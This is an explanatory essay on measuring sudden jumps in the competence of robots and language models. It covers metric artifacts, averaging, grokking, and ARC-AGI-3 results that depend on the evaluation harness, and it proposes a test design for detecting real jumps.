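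A large, sudden gain is not sufficient for creativity either. Suppose dust on the storeroom robot's camera has cut its success rate to 5%. The owner wipes the lens, and the next day the robot delivers 95% of its boxes. The robot contributed nothing to this gain. Or suppose the owner bolts a hook to the robot's arm and installs a program for using it. The robot now retrieves most boxes from the gap, where it always failed before. This time its problem space has changed as well, but any creativity belongs to whoever thought of the hook. A sudden gain can also come from a stored grasp that the robot happened to try last.

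A jump can still be evidence of creativity, but the strength of that evidence depends on what else could have caused the jump. Suppose a tester examines 1,000 improvements in robots' success rates, 50 of which came from creative solutions. Of those 50, 30 were jumps, as were 95 of the other 950. The chance that a jump came from a creative solution is therefore 30 in 125, or 24%. If the tester can use maintenance records and tests of the robots' stored actions to explain 85 of the 95 other jumps, the chance for the remaining jumps rises to 30 in 40, or 75%. But a tester who looked only at jumps would miss 20 of the 50 creative solutions.

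## Measuring a jump in competence

Before using a jump in competence as evidence of creativity, a tester has to establish that the jump happened. A score can jump even when the underlying ability grows smoothly. Averaging across learners can also make abrupt improvements in each learner look gradual.

### Small gains in long tasks

Suppose a delivery takes the storeroom robot 30 steps, and any mistake ruins the delivery. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the delivery succeeds with probability *p*³⁰.

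| Reliability per step | Average number of good steps out of 30 | Successful deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 27.0 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 74% |

Reliability per step rises by nine percentage points, and the delivery rate rises by 70. If practice adds one point of reliability per month, the first month adds less than 2 points to the delivery rate and the ninth adds 19. To someone who counts only deliveries, the robot will seem to hardly improve for months and then improve quickly.

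The delivery rate is a valid measure. The owner wants boxes on the bench, and 74% is worth far more to her than 4%. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the robot acquired a new ability in the ninth month.

A robot could also go from 4% to 74% overnight if it learned to notice a failed step and try it once more. It would still get 90% of steps right at the first attempt, but a step would now fail only if both attempts failed. That happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so reliability per step would be 0.99. To tell this robot from the one that practised for nine months, the tester has to record first attempts separately and take measurements between the beginning and the end.

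### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about such jumps in language models since 2022. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they had 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and then did clearly better. Extending the curve of the smaller models' scores would not have predicted this improvement.

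Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the metric often creates the jump. A sum usually counts as correct only if every digit is right, so it works like the 30-step delivery. When they gave partial credit based on how many pieces of the answer would need to change, the same models improved smoothly with size. Small test sets add to the effect, because a model that gets one question in 1,000 right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics that give no partial credit. By choosing a suitable metric, they also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

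Wei and colleagues found that, on several tasks, the probability models gave to the right answer was already improving at sizes where their accuracy was no better than guessing.

The choice of metric does not explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction had improved past a certain point, even when scored with metrics that give partial credit.

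How steep a rise looks depends on the scale, and a tester can make almost any curve steeper or flatter by squaring the scores or taking logarithms. Rescaling changes the distances between measured values, but it does not add or remove intermediate levels. This is a reason to define a jump as a large gain without intermediate levels rather than as a steep gain. But an all-or-nothing metric on a single task can still hide intermediate levels, because it has only two values.

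### Smooth averages of abrupt learners

The opposite error is to miss a jump by averaging across robots. Suppose ten robots discover how to scoop with the tray, one per day. Each robot's success rate on boxes in the gap goes from 0 to 100% within a day, but the average rises by 10 points a day for ten days, so the improvement looks gradual.

In *The learning curve* (2004), Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam showed that averaging across animals had hidden abrupt learning in experiments. Textbooks draw learning as a curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Gallistel and colleagues re-examined the records of individual animals in several standard experiments, including ones in which pigeons learned to peck a lit key and mice learned to find a platform hidden under water. Most individual curves rose abruptly, often in close to a single step, at a different time for each animal. The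 researchers concluded that the group's average does not show how quickly individuals learn, and recommended recording when each animal begins to respond.

Neural networks show a similar pattern. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models many times from different random starting values. On some tasks, such as handling longer sequences than those in training, a run tended to end either well or badly, with few results in between. The chance of ending well rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden breakthrough where a run happened to succeed. With other starting values, the breakthrough would have appeared at a different size, or the trend would have looked nearly straight.

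This result resolves much of the earlier dispute. The difference between a model that has an ability and one that lacks it can be real and large, even though the probability of getting a model that has it grows smoothly with size. One training run per size is therefore too few to determine the size at which an ability appears. Companies rarely train a frontier model twice, so outsiders cannot check this for the largest models.

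Analyzing individual curves can also produce a false jump. Every noisy record has a day on which the score rose the most, so if a tester lines up many records by that day, their average will show a step even if competence never changed. A tester can avoid this by splitting each day's trials into two halves, finding the day of the change in one half, and measuring the size of the change in the other.

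### Progress before the score moves

An abrupt change can also follow long preparation that doesn't show up in test scores. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock, and kept part of each table hidden. In one experiment with division, the network answered the training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps but did badly on the hidden ones. Its accuracy on the hidden examples came close to perfect only after nearly a million steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

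Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network added numbers, with sums wrapping around to 0 at 113. It had learned to represent each number by waves (sines and cosines) of a few frequencies, and to add two numbers by combining their waves. Nanda and colleagues could therefore measure how much the network relied on the waves by removing them from its calculation and seeing how much worse it did on the training examples.

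By this measure, the network memorised the training examples during the first 1,400 passes through the data. It then gradually built up the wave method until about pass 9,400, while its answers to hidden examples stayed poor. Between then and about pass 14,000, it shed the memorised answers and its accuracy on the hidden examples rose sharply. A tester who tracked only that accuracy would have seen no progress for about 9,000 passes.

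Partial credit does not remove this jump, because the network's answers to examples outside its training set were bad until late in training. The mechanism inside the network developed gradually, but Nanda and colleagues could measure this only because they had already worked out the method the trained network used. Their measure therefore could not have given advance warning of the jump. Nobody has such a complete account of a large robot policy.

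For language-model agents, testers can use recorded reasoning as a cruder substitute. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which makes a series of puzzle tests, wrote out a winning strategy for each of its public games and had coding agents compare each model's reasoning with it to find where the model went wrong. A tester could use the same records to count how many of a game's rules a model states correctly before it can win. That count might rise before the model starts winning, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably show what determines its actions.

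### One first time per problem

Testers usually reduce noise by repeating a trial, but a creative solution is new to each solver only once. With people, they can only test more people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public, each of whom saw a game once and had one attempt at it. A program can repeat the same problem because a tester can delete its memory between attempts. If a fixed copy of the robot's program frees the box in 30 of 100 fresh starts, its chance of solving that problem is about 30%, but it may fail every other problem of the kind. The tester therefore needs many problems, and creative problems take a lot of work to make, so samples tend to be small.

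Suppose the tester has 40 comparable problems and gives the robot 20 of them before a period of training and the other 20 afterwards. It solves none before and five after. If training made no difference, the five solved problems would be equally likely to be any five of the 40. The probability that all five fall into the second group is

C(20, 5) / C(40, 5) = 15,504 / 658,008 ≈ 0.024

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. This is the one-sided Fisher exact test. The result is fairly good evidence that the robot improved, though with four solved problems instead of five the probability would have been 0.053, above the usual limit of 0.05.

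A rise from 0 out of 20 to 25% is no evidence that the robot improved suddenly. A robot with a 10% chance of solving each problem would fail all 20 about one time in eight, so the first score does not show that the robot was unable to solve such problems before. Its success rate might have climbed steadily from 10% to 25%.

Adding tests between the first and last helps more than using a larger sample at either one. Suppose a robot is given 20 new problems at each of five monthly tests and solves 0, 0, 0, 5 and 5. If its success rate had climbed in equal steps from 0 to 25%, it would have been 6.25% at the second test and 12.5% at the third. The chance that the robot would solve no problems at either test is 0.9375²⁰ × 0.875²⁰, or about 2%, so a steady climb over the whole period is unlikely. A gradual climb within the month between the third and fourth tests remains possible, and only more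 tests in that month could rule it out.

### ARC-AGI-3

Among tests of novel problems, the steepest recent rise in scores was on the benchmark described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). It consists of 135 small games, each with several levels, played on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by experiment. Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, wants tests to use situations that a system's developers have not prepared for, and the games are designed to provide them. At least two out of about ten people solved each game without having seen it before. Official tests of commercial models use 55 unpublished games.

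The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number a typical successful person needs:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than the person. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15.

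These rules can magnify a moderate improvement. Suppose a model completes the first two of five levels, using three times as many actions as people need. It scores 3/15 × 1/9 = 2.2%. A later model completes four levels, using one and a half times as many actions as people need, and scores 10/15 × 4/9 = 29.6%. The later model completes twice as many levels and uses half as many actions relative to people, but its score is about 13 times as high.

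The actual scores rose even more. The table lists successive record scores on the official test with its standard harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and context.

| Model | Date (2026) | Score | Gain in points | Multiple of previous score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by July | 1.5% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | 7.78% | 6.3 | 5.2 |
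| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.16% | 22.4 | 3.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 32.5 | 2.1 |

The figure for Opus 4.8 comes from Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the dated July scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the last one from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra made the biggest gain in percentage points, while GPT-5.6 Sol made the biggest proportional gain. However, when scores are this close to zero, small changes in them can greatly alter the proportions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported only 0.25% for Opus 4.6 in March. The higher figure came after ARC Prize changed the scoring to compare models with the median human player instead of the second-best.

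The scoring formula exaggerates the rise, but a simple count of completed levels would also show a large one. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so every completed level earns at least (1/5)² = 4%. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% overall, so it completed at most 0.5/4, or one eighth, of the levels, counted by weight. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so Astra completed at least 62.7%. The weighted share of completed levels therefore rose at least fivefold, compared with 125-fold for the score.

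The leading models as a group did not jump, because there were several intermediate levels between March and September. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic's "Fable-class" models add another level at around 20%. Astra adds more, since with less reasoning per action it scored 17.5%, 35.2%, 38.6%, 54.8% and 59.3% on the standard harness.

Individual games may be different. ARC Prize reports a "more binary-like pattern", in which the best models play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game's mechanics. It had expected that even a model able to finish a game would need many more actions than a person. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 solved five games no earlier model had solved, four of them at or above the human level. An overall score near 63% could mean that a model gets about 63% in every one of the 55 games,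 or full marks in about 35 and nothing in the rest. As with Gallistel's animals, the average doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

### The same model in another harness

ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another called the Provider Adapter. The difference came from the harness. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condense long histories.

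| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more in the adapter with reasoning switched off than on the standard harness with reasoning at its maximum. Someone who had tested only in the adapter would conclude that the amount of reasoning makes almost no difference. The small differences between the adapter scores are hard to interpret because ARC Prize bases each official score on a single run.

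OpenAI had found a similar effect about five weeks earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. When the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. The model's parameters were the same in both tests, so a change of settings between two test dates could look like a sudden jump in competence even though the model had learned nothing.

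The company, which has an interest in high scores, ran this comparison itself on public games. ARC Prize's later results with Astra make the general effect credible. A developer can also go much further by building game strategies into a harness. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to do this for a few known games, and one harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

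Whether to count a harness effect as part of the system's performance depends on what the tester wants to compare. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, considers general settings acceptable if they are available to every customer, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. He admits that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue" but accepts this if testers report the settings and the cost. That seems reasonable for someone choosing a product, but testing whether a model's competence jumped requires keeping the harness the same.

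In September, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits it did too. The 92-point difference combines a change of model with a change of harness. On the standard harness, the newer model scored 54.9 points higher than Sol, and moving it to the adapter added another 37.2. These amounts don't cleanly separate the effects of the model and the harness, because the adapter might have helped Sol by more or less than it helped Astra. Finding out would require Sol's score in the adapter on the same unpublished games, but OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the public ones.

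The same problem affects ARC Prize's running list of results, which does not include the harness for each entry. The list has GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches the adapter score, while the July entries match scores from the standard harness. A chart drawn from the list would therefore show the record rising from 30% in July to almost 100% in September, although on the standard harness it rose to 63%.

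It also contains newer results, including 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on November 10, 2026, and 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 a week later. Of the 15 models with a score on this benchmark from September 2 onwards, six scored above 96%, seven scored about 10% or less, and two fell in between, at 35% and 72%. This looks like the split between good and bad runs that Zhao and colleagues found, but it could also come from the harness if the high scores come from the adapter and the low ones from the standard version. The benchmark can also no longer show whether the best models jump again, since a model at 100% can't score any higher.

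### A steady index beside a steep benchmark

Over the same period, a broader measure rose at an almost constant rate. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. It treats each benchmark as having a difficulty *D* and a steepness *k*, and assumes that a model with capability *C* scores

1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

Epoch AI's scores for the best models rose from about 142 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1) to 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

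Under this formula, a steady rise in capability can produce a steep rise on one benchmark. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a steepness of 1, a model at 160 scores 0.7%, one at 163 scores 12%, one at 165 scores 50%, one at 167 scores 88%, and one at 170 scores 99%. If capability grows by 15 points a year, the rise from 0.7% to 99% takes eight months. Half a year before that rise starts, hardly anyone would notice any progress on this benchmark.

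So the ARC-AGI-3 scores alone do not show that general capability grew faster in the summer of 2026, but the steady index does not rule out a jump in a particular ability. Combining benchmarks smooths out changes in any one of them. In a plain average of 40 benchmarks, going from 0 to 100% on one would add only 2.5 points. ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what the best models can do. General capability may have grown steadily while the ability to explore unfamiliar games jumped.

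A steep rise on a single benchmark can also come from training aimed at that kind of task. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder compares its ARC-AGI-3 results with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved far less over Opus 4.8. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. A second benchmark of the same kind but in a different format is therefore a useful check on any sudden gain.

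### A test for jumps

Suppose the storeroom robot's developer wants to know whether its ability to free trapped boxes will grow gradually or jump during 20 weeks of training. She can save a copy of its program every week, and more often if a change seems near. After training ends, someone else designs 40 new problems with trapped boxes, and every saved copy attempts all of them with its memory of other attempts deleted. The problems are therefore new to every copy. Because all copies get the same problems, differences in difficulty cannot cause a difference between weeks.

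This solves the one-time problem only for systems that testers can copy and reset. A person, or a robot that keeps learning and cannot be restored to an earlier state, needs a new set of problems each time, and the tester has to show that the sets are equally hard. Even experienced testers find this difficult. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper describes the public games as easier than the unpublished ones, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones, which fits the paper's description.

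The problems should differ enough that solving one does not reveal how to solve the next. ARC Prize treats two games as probably too similar if a program that solves both is less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. It also requires that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except for introductory levels. Similar checks would keep the robot's trapped-box problems from being 40 copies of one problem or being solvable by random arm movements.

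For every attempt, the tester records whether the box came out, how far it moved, how many actions the robot used and how reliable its individual movements were. If the delivery rate jumps while reliability per movement rises steadily, the 30-step calculation may explain the jump. She can check by computing the expected delivery rate from the measured reliability. If she expects 21% and observes 74%, mistakes are not independent or the robot has started doing something else, such as retrying.

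She should also write down a forecast before looking at the later copies. For example, she could fit a curve to the first ten weeks and state the range she expects for the next ten. Without a forecast, she could easily mistake a bend in the curve for a break in the trend. In July 2026, when the record on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, Alberto remarked that extending the line on the chart would put scores near the maximum by the end of the year. They got there, at least with the Provider Adapter, so the later scores are less of a break than they seem from the March result alone. However, one informal guess is weak evidence, and he did not say which harness he had in mind. ARC Prize had wrongly expected models to remain less efficient than people, so how efficiently Astra plays was more of a surprise than when it succeeded.

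If a jump remains, the tester removes possible causes one at a time. She could delete the robot's scooping action, restore last week's camera software or retrain without a group of training videos. One possible cause of Astra's gain is the compact notation it invented for its notes. It wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which let it fit objects, rules and unfinished plans into the little memory that the standard harness allows. A tester could make Astra write its notes in ordinary sentences of the same total length. If its score fell to Sol's level, the notation would be a good explanation of the gain. If the score stayed the same, the notation might still have helped, because a model that loses one method may use another.

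| Part of the test | Explanation it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Several metrics, with partial credit | An all-or-nothing or squared score magnified a gradual gain | Gradual changes inside the system that no behaviour reveals |
| Frequent saved copies, each with its own curve | The tester missed intermediate levels or averaged a jump away | A rapid but gradual change between two copies |
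| Unseen problems of equal difficulty | Remembered answers, or an easier set after training | Training on other problems of the same kind |
| The same harness throughout | New memory or tools around the model caused the gain | Whether another harness would have revealed the ability earlier |
| A forecast made beforehand | Ordinary growth looks like a jump in hindsight | Whether the forecast used the right kind of curve |
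| Removing candidate causes | A cause whose removal leaves the gain intact was necessary for it | Causes nobody thought of, or several that can replace one another |

The published results for ARC-AGI-3 meet only some of these conditions. The unpublished games and the standard harness allow a reasonable comparison between July and September, and ARC Prize publishes recordings of individual games. But OpenAI released Sol and Astra about two months apart and has not published scores for versions in between. People outside the company therefore cannot tell whether its models improved gradually or jumped during those months, and OpenAI may not know either unless it saved and tested the intermediate versions.
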